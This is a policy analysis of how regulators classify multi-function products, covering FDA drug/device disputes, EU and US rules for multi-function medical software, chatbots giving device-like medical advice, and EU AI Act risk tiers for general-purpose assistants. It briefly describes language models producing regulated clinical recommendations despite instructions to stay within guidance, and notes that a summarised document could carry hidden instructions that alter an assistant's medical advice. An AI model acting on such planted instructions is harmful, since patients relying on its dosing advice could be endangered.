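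The FDA may have been right about the science all along and explained itself badly, or it may have decided on the result and then looked for a test to support it. Collyer seemed to suspect something like the latter in 2012, when she wrote that the agency's expansive language showed it knew the spray could otherwise be a device. Either way, five years and five months passed between the company's request and the third decision, and the FDA had still not begun to review whether the spray was safe and effective.

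The case also left open how generally the FDA should describe a product's purpose. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief in the second lawsuit, warned that most products would have only one purpose if the FDA could describe it in the most general terms. The judge said only that the agency's choice was reasonable for this product. A regulator would have the same difficulty with an AI assistant, because it could describe the assistant as having the single purpose of "helping the user" or as having dozens of more specific purposes.

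### When a product meets two definitions

The FDA argued in the Prevor case that a liquid could not be a device. In the Genus case, it accepted that a product appeared to be a device but still regulated it as a drug.

Genus Medical Technologies makes Vanilla SilQ, a barium sulfate contrast agent that patients drink to coat the digestive tract so it shows up better on X-rays. Barium sulfate is inert, and Genus and the FDA agreed that the drink appeared to meet the definition of a device. Some other contrast agents work through chemical action or metabolism, so they can only be drugs. The FDA wanted to regulate all contrast agents the same way, and only drug law covered them all.

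This aim was defensible. In 1997 a district court had criticised the FDA for regulating nearly identical contrast agents differently for no apparent reason, and had assumed that the agency could choose how to treat products that met both definitions.

In April 2021, the D.C. Circuit decided in *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* that the FDA could not choose to regulate a medical device as a drug. The definitions of drug and device both cover products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but the device definition adds further conditions, so every device also meets the definition of a drug. The majority reasoned that if the FDA could choose between the two whenever a product met both, it could regulate any device as a drug.

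The judges doubted that Congress had meant to give the FDA so much power. Device law sorts products into three classes by risk. Those in the lowest class face only general controls, and usually only those in the highest need approval before sale. There would be little point in grading devices this way if the FDA could regulate any of them as drugs, whatever their risk. The FDA also could not identify a limit to its discretion beyond the ordinary rule that an agency must not act arbitrarily. The majority therefore applied the principle that a specific legal provision overrides a general one. A product that meets the definitions of both a drug and a device must be regulated as a device, with an exception for combination products.

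Judge Pillard agreed that the FDA should lose but thought her colleagues had gone too far. In her view, the definitions of drug and device overlap only partly, because a device also has to be an "instrument", an "implant" or something similar, and applying those words requires judgement. Her example was nanotechnology that a patient swallows or is injected with to carry light to cancer cells. If it works by a purely physical process, it might plausibly count as either a drug or a device. Pillard would have let the FDA choose in such cases if it gave proper reasons, and would have sent the Vanilla SilQ case back to the agency for a better explanation.

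Genus concerned only whether a product is legally a drug or a device, though it can be misread as a case about lead centres. Vanilla SilQ was not a combination product, and the court did not apply the primary mode of action and expressly excluded combination products from its ruling. It also did not decide whether Vanilla SilQ is a device, because the FDA had never properly examined the question.

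The ruling did affect combination products indirectly. An ordinary drug can become a combination product if the FDA has to treat part of it as a device after previously ignoring that part or counting it as a drug. This happened to Eyenovia, which had applied for approval of a spray that widens the pupil for eye examinations. According to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Reclassification Of Certain Drugs As Devices May Be 'Seismic Event'*, the FDA reclassified the spray as a drug-device combination and declined to approve the application as it stood, so Eyenovia had to prepare more documents and apply again. A trade association reported that other companies might have to delay nearly finished applications to adapt them to the new requirements.

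### How the agency and Congress responded

That August, FDA (2021) announced that the government had decided not to appeal. The agency said it would now regulate products meeting both definitions as devices, unless the law indicated otherwise, and would publish a list of approved drugs that should change category. It invited comments until the end of November.

Congress stepped in before the change went very far. A section of the spending law signed on 29 December 2022 deems all contrast agents, radioactive drugs and over-the-counter monograph drugs to be drugs. Over-the-counter monograph drugs are non-prescription medicines that companies can sell under standard FDA conditions. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Congress Clarifies the Regulatory Classification of Contrast Agents* says the law ended the uncertainty for these groups, some of which the FDA had regulated as drugs for decades.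 In June 2024 the FDA said it saw no need for further notices about the transition.

Contrast agents, including the kind Genus makes, became drugs again after about 20 months. The FDA got the result it had wanted, but through a list Congress wrote rather than its own discretion. The court's rule still matters for products outside the three groups. The Pink Sheet's *Contrast Agents Regain 'Drug' Status* reported that the agency would have to assess certain eye products case by case.

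Regulating similar products alike is fair to competitors and easier for reviewers, but it can put a fairly harmless product on an expensive route because of what the others do. Following the definitions strictly avoids that, but it splits groups that doctors and companies think of as one. Congress settled the dispute for contrast agents, but it can hardly do so for every new product.

### Delays between centres

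A lead centre that consults another centre has to wait for staff who have their own applications to deal with. By 2014 companies were complaining of confusion and delay, which they attributed to poor communication between centres in a survey that an industry group, the Combination Products Coalition, gave the FDA. The agency's planning office then ran its own study between September 2014 and January 2015. It held two focus groups with device centre staff and two with drug centre staff, and interviewed 18 other people involved in reviews.

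The results appear in FDA's *Combination Product Review, Intercenter Consult Process Study* (2015). The number of consultations had risen dramatically since 2003, while the number of new applications for combination products had been fairly steady since 2007. Staff most often raised four problems:

- The centres had different timetables, standards and ways of managing a review, so reviewers did not share a sense of what was urgent.
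- Reviewers could not quickly get into another centre's databases.
- Staff often did not know where to send a request, and many requests were incomplete.
- The lead centre did not pay for the time that other centres spent on its requests.

The last of these gives consulted centres a reason to put their own work first. The study found that they sometimes did, though most groups still met their deadlines. Because the study was qualitative, it is better for identifying causes than for measuring the delay each one produced. It also included no focus groups with the biologics centre.

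In 2016 the FDA set timelines for consultations and clarified who was responsible for what, but demand for help was still growing. Its Office of Combination Products responded to 978 requests for assistance from centres and companies in the 2016 fiscal year, up from 700 the year before, according to the *FY 2016 OCP Performance Report*.

*Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), which the FDA commissioned from the consultancy Eastern Research Group, provides better numbers. It examined 86 consultations on 34 applications that were active between September 2018 and January 2020. In every case, the drug centre had asked the device centre for help.

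| Step | Target | Share that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Drug centre sends the request | 7 to 14 days after the application arrives | 56% |
| Device centre assigns a reviewer | 9 to 17 days after the application arrives | 38% |
| Device centre completes its advice | The date the drug centre asked for | 34% |

These results are poor, and the delays tended to compound. The device centre assigned a reviewer within two or three days of receiving a request 53% of the time, but many requests had already arrived late. Some had first gone to the wrong group. Others lacked the information needed to tell who should answer, and device staff then struggled to get into the drug centre's databases to find out. The FDA's 2015 study had recommended fixing that problem.

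There are reasons to be cautious about the figures. The FDA introduced a new system for handling requests partway through the period, in May 2019, and staff were nearly unanimous that it was inefficient. Some deadlines were unreasonably short, and device reviewers sometimes emailed their advice before sending it officially. Drug centre staff thought the advice was good once a reviewer had the case. Eastern Research Group judged the process "fundamentally sound". That seems fair if the lead centre only has to get the expertise it needs eventually, but it is harder to defend on timeliness, because some companies received the device centre's comments only around or after the end of the 30-day safety review that precedes human trials.

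This evidence shows that naming a lead regulator is the easy part, and that a consulted regulator needs its own time and money for the work, as well as access to the file. None of it shows that late advice led the FDA to approve a bad product.

### Describing a product to reach the easier route

Genus estimated that getting Vanilla SilQ cleared as a device would cost about $60,000, while getting it approved as a drug would cost more than $500,000, plus more than $186,000 a year to keep it on the market. Genus was suing over the classification and had reason to emphasise the gap, but the D.C. Circuit accepted that the drug route costs more on average.

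With that much money at stake, companies have an incentive to describe their products as devices. They can do this without lying by choosing which purpose to call the main one, which effects to mention first and which studies to submit.

In its request, for example, Prevor told the FDA that chemistry provided only about a tenth of the spray's effect. But the FDA noted that the company's website credited the spray's chemical properties with improving on water and stopping corrosive substances from acting on the skin. Prevor had also applied for device clearance, then withdrew the application after the device centre warned that the spray might be a combination product led by a drug.

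Eastern Research Group found signs of the same incentive in a larger sample. It examined 46 requests for an informal opinion on classification or assignment, and in 57% of them the FDA had to ask for more information before it could start. Some companies were reluctant to provide information that might not support the answer they wanted. Others had early-stage products and were still working out how to describe them. The evaluation does not give a number for each group, so readers cannot tell from it how common strategic description is. Requests took between zero and 287 days to reach an acceptable state, with a median of nine.

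The FDA has some protection against this. Besides the request itself, it can consult published research and the company's advertising, as the 2014 Prevor ruling confirmed. It also helps that most of the duties that come with each part of a combination product apply whichever centre leads.

That protection disappears if the company persuades the agency that the product contains no drug. Prevor wanted this outcome, which would have removed the drug duties. Layered duties therefore reduce the incentive to argue about which part is dominant, but they make the classification of each part more important. AI providers can do something similar by using disclaimers to keep risky uses outside a system's intended purpose.

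### How often is the lead centre wrong?

According to the FDA, most of the assignments it made before 2005 would have been the same under the definition of primary mode of action it adopted that year. If so, the long period without a definition did less damage than companies feared, and assignment by primary mode of action is fairly stable for ordinary products. The small number of formal disputes is consistent with this.

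The statement is hard to check, however. The FDA told the court in the second Prevor case that it generally cannot release its classification decisions, because they contain trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The agency also wrote the definition with its past decisions in view, so the two should usually agree, and their agreement does not show that those decisions were right.

At least one product, the decontamination lotion, is probably an exception. During the Prevor dispute, the FDA conceded that it might have been wrong to attribute the lotion's primary mode of action to the sponge, a decision it made before the two-step fallback existed. It said that if it were deciding again, it probably could not identify a primary mode of action with reasonable certainty and might well send the product to the drug centre.

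Prevor had also cited medical maggots, which the FDA regulates as a device and which clean wounds by eating dead tissue. The agency replied that the decision was a one-off and not a valid precedent. That is a little awkward because the fallback starts by looking for similar products, and a company may not know which past decisions the agency still accepts as precedents.

Harm to patients would be much stronger evidence of failure than an inconsistent assignment. Drug-eluting stents and spinal cages with a bone-growth protein are natural cases to examine, because both were assigned to the device centre even though each contains a potent drug or biological product. Any link between harm from these products and the choice of lead centre is unproven. Proving one would require showing that another centre would have demanded a study that the device centre did not, and that the study would have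 revealed the problem in time.

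## How are medical devices and software with several functions put into risk classes?

A stent or a prefilled syringe has a few physical parts, and each part belongs to a known branch of medical law. Software is harder to divide because one program may book a patient's appointments, store test results and check a scan for tumours, using code that one team writes and ships in a single update.

The EU and the US treat medical products with several functions very differently. The EU sets the risk class of the whole device by its most dangerous medical use. In the US, the FDA reviews only the functions that count as devices, then checks whether the rest of the product could interfere with them.

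### The strictest rule in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes, which are, from lowest to highest, I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class I device can usually declare for itself that the device meets the requirements. Higher classes need an assessment by an outside body, and class III gets the most scrutiny. The need for an outside assessment can also make an AI system high-risk under the AI Act.

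Annex VIII of the Regulation contains the classification rules and some instructions for applying them. If a device is not meant solely or principally for one part of the body, its class depends on "the most critical specified use". This instruction is about parts of the body, although people sometimes quote it as if it covered every device with several uses. A second instruction matters more for software. If several rules or sub-rules fit what the device is for, "the strictest rule and sub-rule" apply, so the device goes into the higher class.

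Most medical software falls under Rule 11, which has several sub-rules of its own.

| What the software is for | Class |
|---|---|
| Informing decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
| Monitoring physiological processes | IIa |
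| Monitoring vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else with a medical purpose | I |

Suppose a company sells an app to stroke clinics. One function monitors how patients walk during recovery, and another analyses brain scans to help doctors choose a treatment in the first hours after a stroke. On its own, the walking monitor would probably be class IIa. The scan function is class III because a wrong treatment decision could kill the patient. Both sub-rules apply to the same device, so the stricter one determines its class, and the whole app is class III, including the walking monitor.

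If the company sold the walking monitor as a separate product, the monitor would return to class IIa. Software that is independent of any other device is classified on its own, while software that drives a device or influences its use takes that device's class. A company can therefore save some work by splitting a product in two, and has a reason not to add a higher-risk function to a lower-risk one.

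The strictest rule compares only medical purposes, which makes it milder than the highest-risk rule for AI systems. If the stroke app also contained a staff rota, the rota would have no class of its own and would not affect the app's class. MDCG, a group of member-state representatives that issues non-binding guidance on the Regulation, leaves it to the manufacturer to identify the boundaries between medical and non-medical modules. One of the Regulation's recitals also states that software for general purposes is not a medical device, even when people use it in healthcare.

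### When a device contains a medicine

The EU also has rules for combination products. When a medicine is an integral part of a device, the Regulation distinguishes products in which the medicine's action is ancillary from those in which it is principal.

If the medicine's action is ancillary, the product is a device. Rule 14 then puts it in class III, and the outside body must get a scientific opinion on the medicine from a medicines authority. A drug-eluting stent is treated this way because its drug has only a secondary role. If the medicine's action is principal, medicines law governs the whole product, but the device part must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements for devices.

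The EU test of which action is dominant closely resembles the American test of primary mode of action, but it determines which body of law governs the product, not only who leads the review. The EU then applies a stricter rule to products that remain devices, under which even a medicine with a minor role puts the device in the top class. Regulators can therefore use the two rules in sequence, choosing the law by the dominant action and then setting the tier by whether a hazard is present.

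### Reviewing only the device functions in the United States

The American approach starts from another part of the 21st Century Cures Act. If a product has one software function that is a medical device and another that is not, the FDA cannot regulate the second as a device, but it can assess how the second affects the first. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) extended this approach to hardware and to functions that are legally devices but do not need FDA review.

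FDA defines a function as a "distinct purpose of the product", which can be all or part of its intended use. A product intended to store, transfer and analyse data therefore has three functions. Congress excluded five kinds of software function from the definition of a device.

| Excluded function | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Administration of a health facility, such as billing and appointments | The purpose is administrative support |
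| Encouraging a healthy lifestyle | It has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease |
| Electronic patient records | It does not interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment |
| Storing, transferring, converting or displaying test results and device data | It does not interpret or analyse them |
| Supporting the decisions of health professionals | It meets four criteria, described below |

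Software in the last three excluded groups still counts as a device if it meets the statutory criteria for the highest device class.

The FDA uses the term "other function" for any function in a product that it is not reviewing. It may be a function that is not a device, a device function that is exempt from review before sale, or a device function for which the agency has chosen not to enforce the rules. Selling any of these with a function that the FDA reviews does not make them subject to review.

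### Checking whether one function can harm another

The manufacturer does most of the checking. It must first decide whether the other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review. FDA suggests looking at whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation, shares necessary code, writes to the same memory, uses the same screen or slows the processor. Two functions can be related without affecting each other. If the manufacturer finds no effect, it records that conclusion and can leave the other function out of its application.

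If there is an effect, the second step is to decide whether it could increase risk or make the function under review perform worse. The other function might create a new hazard, make an existing one more severe, or weaken a safeguard. If so, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk, test that the solution works, and describe all this in the application. If the effect is beneficial, the manufacturer has to confirm that the device function would not be harmed if the helpful function failed, but it needs to tell the FDA about the benefit only if it wants to claim it on the label.

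One of the agency's examples is a smartphone app that detects skin cancer from photographs of moles. The detection software is the function under review, and the phone and its camera are the other functions.

1. The app depends on the camera for its pictures and on the phone for its computing power, so both clearly affect it.
2. The effect could be harmful. A poor picture could lead to a wrong diagnosis, and a slow phone might not run the algorithm properly.
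3. The manufacturer specifies which phones and cameras are good enough, builds in ways of handling errors, and tests the app on that equipment.
4. The FDA reviews the results of those tests, but it does not evaluate the phone or the camera. The software company doesn't have to test the phone's electrical safety either.

Another example is a hand-held blood-clotting test with a docking station that charges it and sends results to the hospital's computers. The FDA would not review the docking station itself, but it would want evidence that charging the battery creates no danger and that the test accepts data only from a trusted hospital system.

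The agency also recommends designing the device function to be as separate as possible from the others, with its own code and data, which makes it easier to review alone. If the functions can't be separated, the manufacturer should explain how they depend on each other and include this in its hazard analysis.

A product can therefore reach the market with FDA clearance while containing functions that FDA has not reviewed. FDA intends to state this in its public summary of the review, though patients are unlikely to read it. After sale, a manufacturer that changes one of the unreviewed functions must repeat the assessment and may need a new application. It must also report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused, even if it can't tell which function was responsible.

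The American policy makes it much easier to add harmless functions to a medical product, but safety then depends on the manufacturer noticing every way one function can affect another. The European rule depends less on this analysis when a device has several medical purposes, because the strictest class applies to all of them.

### What happens when a chatbot gives medical advice

Both systems depend on what the maker intends the product to do. A general-purpose chatbot may have no stated medical purpose and still recommend a treatment when someone asks for one.

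*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether two popular language models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, would produce output like that of a medical device. Neither had FDA authorisation for clinical decision support, which is software that helps a clinician decide on a diagnosis or treatment. The researchers simulated requests from a clinician in a range of medical scenarios. Their prompts included instructions to stay within the FDA's guidelines for decision support that is not a device.

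Despite the instructions, both models readily produced the kind of output that the FDA regulates as a device. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, this happened most often in simulated emergencies. These failures matter because a doctor treating an emergency has little time to check the reasoning behind a recommendation, and the opportunity to check is one of the main reasons the law exempts decision support.

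The models are now several generations old, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often a current chatbot would do the same. It is better evidence that a provider can't determine a product's legal category just by telling the model to stay within it.

The preprint *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024) described model output as "in violation of FDA's requirements". The published version called the output "device-like" and suggested a need for regulation if providers formally deploy the models for clinical use. The later wording is more accurate. A product is a device because its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so a device-like answer does not by itself make the chatbot a device.

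### What the FDA's 2026 guidance covers

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and on wellness products. Gonzalez and Newberger (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026) note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner at the time presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

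The current version of the first document, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria that a decision support function must meet to escape the definition of a device:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
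3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A small change to a function can change whether FDA oversees it. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from their weight, blood pressure and a few similar facts, but it does oversee the same software if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything, and people under time pressure are more inclined to trust a machine.

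FDA has become more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such a function fails the third criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria.

This leniency does not extend to software that advises patients or their carers. The exclusion covers only recommendations to health professionals, and FDA states that functions making recommendations to anyone else meet the definition of a device, though other policies may still spare some of them from enforcement. The same answer from the AI assistant with a dose function could therefore fall outside device law when a nurse receives it and inside when a patient does, and the assistant may have no information about which of them is typing.

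Under its *General Wellness* policy (2026), FDA also does not intend to examine low-risk consumer products whose only purpose is general wellness. An app can encourage exercise or better sleep, but it can't claim to treat an anxiety disorder. It can mention certain chronic diseases, for example by saying that a balanced diet may help people live well with type 2 diabetes.

A product that estimates bodily measurements such as blood pressure falls outside FDA's wellness policy if, for example, it gives guidance on treatment, prompts a specific clinical action or claims medical-grade accuracy. Any of these counts whether it appears in the advertising, the user interface or the way the product works. FDA gives medication dosing as an example of a treatment decision, so an assistant that uses a glucose reading to recommend an insulin dose would fall outside the policy even if it were marketed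 as a wellness product.

The wellness policy covers a product only if all its intended uses are wellness uses. An assistant with even one medical purpose therefore falls outside the policy entirely, although the statute still excludes each of its healthy-lifestyle functions. The same agency thus applies one rule to the whole product and another to each function.

### The position on consumer health chatbots

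The January documents leave a large gap because they do not specify when a general-purpose chatbot becomes a medical one. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI does not specify this either.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging the risk of each function on two scales. The first is what the function does, ranging from giving information that does not direct any action to acting with full autonomy. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A function that explains what a drug is for would usually rank low on both, while one that adjusts a patient's dose without human approval would rank high.

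*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA does not explain which generative AI functions are devices or connect the two scales to the existing device classes. The agency does say that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not the underlying foundation model (its term for a general-purpose model that other companies build on).

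The developer of such a model could voluntarily give the FDA a file of information about it, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing it would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

These are only ideas for now. The FDA's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Covington warns that formal policy could still be months or years away.

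The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, and none appears to use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are therefore using a tool the agency has not reviewed for that purpose.

Martin and Peile (2026) argue in *AI in Medicine* that the FDA already has grounds to act on ChatGPT Health, the health service in OpenAI's chatbot, and should intervene. In their view, the service is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care.

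Intent is hard to prove. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes how providers of general-purpose models commonly warn users not to rely on them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly does so. FDA regulations allow the agency to infer a product's intended use from its design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from the maker's statements. A disclaimer therefore looks less convincing when the company has built a separate section of the product for health questions, and Martin and Peile's argument is much stronger for a dedicated health service like this than for an ordinary chatbot that occasionally answers a medical question.

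### Functions that can be listed and separated

The European rule compares a product's specified uses, so it works only if the provider lists them. The class of a general-purpose chatbot can depend almost entirely on the provider's wording, such as a sentence in the terms of use, even if the model stays the same. If the provider specifies no medical purpose, the software may not be a device at all. If the provider invites people to ask any medical question, some answers will concern decisions that could kill someone, and Rule 11 points to class III, the highest class.

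The American policy depends on functions staying reasonably separate, which is technically difficult with language models. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) describes language-model health applications that give clinical guidance, make diagnoses and take notes. If one model does all three, the answer to the FDA's first question is always yes, because the functions share the model's parameters and often the same screen and conversation.

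The second question is then very hard to answer for each pair of functions. An assistant might read an old prescription while drafting an email and carry the wrong dose into a later answer. A document it summarises could contain hidden instructions that change its medical advice. FDA already tells manufacturers assessing cybersecurity to assume that someone may use another function to harm the device function, deliberately or by accident. That is manageable for a docking station but harder for a chatbot, which has an open-ended set of other functions.

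Updates are also a problem, because retraining a model to write better emails may change how it answers questions about doses. Under the 2020 policy, the manufacturer of the medical function would have to assess the effect of every such change. A manufacturer that licensed the model from someone else may not control when it is updated, or even hear about the update in advance. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to these changes.

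A provider could restore some separation between functions by sending dose questions to a fixed version of the model with its own instructions and approved sources. The FDA could review that version as a device function and treat the rest of the assistant as other functions. This would work only as well as the assistant recognised dose questions, including those asked in the middle of another request, such as one for help writing to a relative.

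## What happens if the riskiest use sets the tier for the whole AI system?

The EU's AI Act has no provision that explicitly assigns a general-purpose system to a risk tier based on its riskiest use. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to add a similar provision in 2022, but lawmakers dropped it before the Act passed. In May 2026 the European Commission revived much of the idea in one paragraph of draft guidance. If the final guidance keeps that paragraph, most general-purpose assistants could be classified as high-risk.

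### What the Council wanted in 2022

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose ones. The maker of a CV-ranking tool would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, but the maker of a general-purpose system that could also rank CVs could have said it never intended that use.

The Council of the EU tried to close this gap in its negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which ministers approved on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use as high-risk systems or build into them, whatever uses the providers intended. A later implementing act would have settled the details. According to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence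 Act*, that act would have followed a consultation and an impact assessment and taken technical feasibility into account.

A provider could avoid these duties by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. To guard against empty disclaimers, the Council required providers to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse also had to take steps to stop it.

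BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, objected that regulating general-purpose AI so broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It warned that Europe would lose access to systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas, and that nobody knew how the rules would affect open-source developers. It wanted an impact assessment first.

In July 2023, a negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2023) still listed general-purpose AI among the issues that needed a solution at a higher level. The final Act dropped the Council's rule. It gave general-purpose models their own chapter and left general-purpose systems under the ordinary test in Article 6, which depends on a system's intended purpose.

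This left it unclear whether an assistant is high-risk just because people can use it for something high-risk. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published before the draft guidance, Dessislava Savova of Clifford Chance suggested that providers could distinguish between designing a system for a use and failing to prevent that use. Regulators might reply that a provider whose usage policy allows a high-risk use has accepted it as one of the system's functions. They could also point to the Act's rules on supervision, which mention general-purpose systems that people can use for at least one high-risk purpose.

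### How paragraph 12 works

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after they were due. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission draft covers systems with several purposes and general-purpose systems. An authority applying it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It reads everything the provider has published or agreed about the system, including the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documents.
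2. It asks whether these present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" without consistently limiting its use or excluding high-risk uses. If so, the intended purpose includes high-risk uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.
3. If the provider has excluded high-risk uses, the authority checks whether its examples, product positioning or overall presentation still promote them. If they do, a statement in the terms of service is not enough.

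The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials, so a single clause that few customers read will rarely help.

According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), paragraph 12 of the draft effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and it "may set a high bar" for rebutting that presumption. The firm notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, which all touch on listed areas. For those providers the Commission's reading seems right, because a company that advertises a chatbot for sorting CVs can hardly claim that it never intended that use.

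The reading is less secure when a provider says nothing about high-risk uses. If an assistant is offered "for any task at work", its intended purpose arguably includes ranking applicants. But the Commission also relies on whether a use is reasonably foreseeable, and the Act uses that phrase for misuse, which by definition falls outside the intended purpose. A provider could argue in court that paragraph 12 wrongly turns foreseeable misuse into intended use just because the provider didn't mention it.

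Paragraph 12 differs from the Council's 2022 text in ways that matter for providers.

| | Council text, December 2022 | Draft guidelines, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system in | People might use it as a high-risk system or as part of one | The provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses |
| How the provider gets out | An explicit exclusion in the instructions or accompanying information, made in good faith | Clear and consistent limits in all materials |
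| Duties that follow | Some high-risk requirements, adapted by a later act | All the high-risk duties |
| Provider's response to known misuse | Must act to stop it | Not mentioned |
| Legal force | Binding, if it had become law | Not binding |

The Commission's version is stricter about what the provider writes and the duties that follow, but more lenient about what the provider does once customers ignore the exclusion. Other parts of the Act may still require action in that case.

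### Is this the final text?

Paragraph 12 is still a draft. The consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (July 2026) lists them among the documents the Commission has yet to issue. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year.

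The Commission does not appear to have finalised the guidelines by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) covers the Commission's new documents up to 24 November but does not mention final guidelines. The 19 May wording is therefore the latest, and the Commission could still soften it.

The final guidelines will not be binding either, but Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them, so a provider that disagrees will need to document a well-reasoned case for its position.

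### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties and set fixed dates.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as ranking job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if their design has not changed |

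The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, so without standards every provider has to work out for itself what is good enough. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The Commission had originally proposed the new dates as backstops, with an earlier start if standards and guidance were ready, as Pinsent Masons explains, but lawmakers preferred certainty.

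If a high-risk system is launched before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its provider significantly changes the design. The launch date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. This grace period makes sense for a lift or a scanner, which may stay the same for years, but it will probably be of little use to the provider of an AI assistant, because replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change and providers now do that several times a year.

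### Applying the rule to the assistant

The assistant described earlier handles email, applicant ranking, drug doses and laboratory biology. Only applicant ranking is clearly high-risk, but under the highest-risk rule it makes the whole assistant high-risk from 2 December 2027.

Removing the ranking button would not be enough under paragraph 12. If the provider still sold the assistant for any kind of work, its intended purpose could include ranking applicants, scoring exams and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The assistant could be high-risk because of uses that nobody at the company had discussed.

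The dose function is harder to bring in this way, because medical device law decides whether the assistant is a medical device, and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cannot change that. The biology function does not affect the result because it is not on the list. The highest-risk rule selects the highest legal tier among a system's functions, so it does not account for dangers that the tiers leave out.

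Once the assistant is high-risk, the duties also cover its email drafting.

| Duty | What it means for email drafting |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The provider considers what a bad draft could do, and will usually find little to fix |
| Data quality | The rules cover the data used to train the model, which the email function shares |
| Record-keeping | The system must be able to log events automatically, including while people write emails |
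| Human oversight | People must be able to check and override the output, as a user who reads a draft before sending it already does |
| Accuracy and security | The provider tests the function, though it is hard to define an accurate email |
| Quality management and monitoring after sale | The provider's procedures cover the whole product |

Even if the riskiest use sets the tier, a low-risk function should need little testing of its own, because the Act tells providers to apply the requirements in light of the system's intended purpose. Providers also carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most listed uses, including recruitment. Only biometric systems among those uses may currently need outside assessment. But if the dose function made the assistant a medical device, an outside body would have to examine the product, and the file it reviews could include the email function.

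Customers may have more reason to complain, because a company that uses the assistant only for email would, on a literal reading, be deploying a high-risk system. It would have to assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a listed high-risk system, so a town council could have to do this even if it used the assistant only to write newsletters. Uuk reports that these deployers will have to use an official template and send the results to the authorities.

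CEE Legal Matters raises a similar problem with a hypothetical version of ChatGPT whose provider bans CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. It is unclear whether the whole product would then be high-risk or only the version those clients use. The article suggests treating the two versions as different systems with different purposes, because burdening everyone else would be disproportionate. That seems sensible, but it departs from the highest-risk rule by letting the provider decide where one system ends and another begins.

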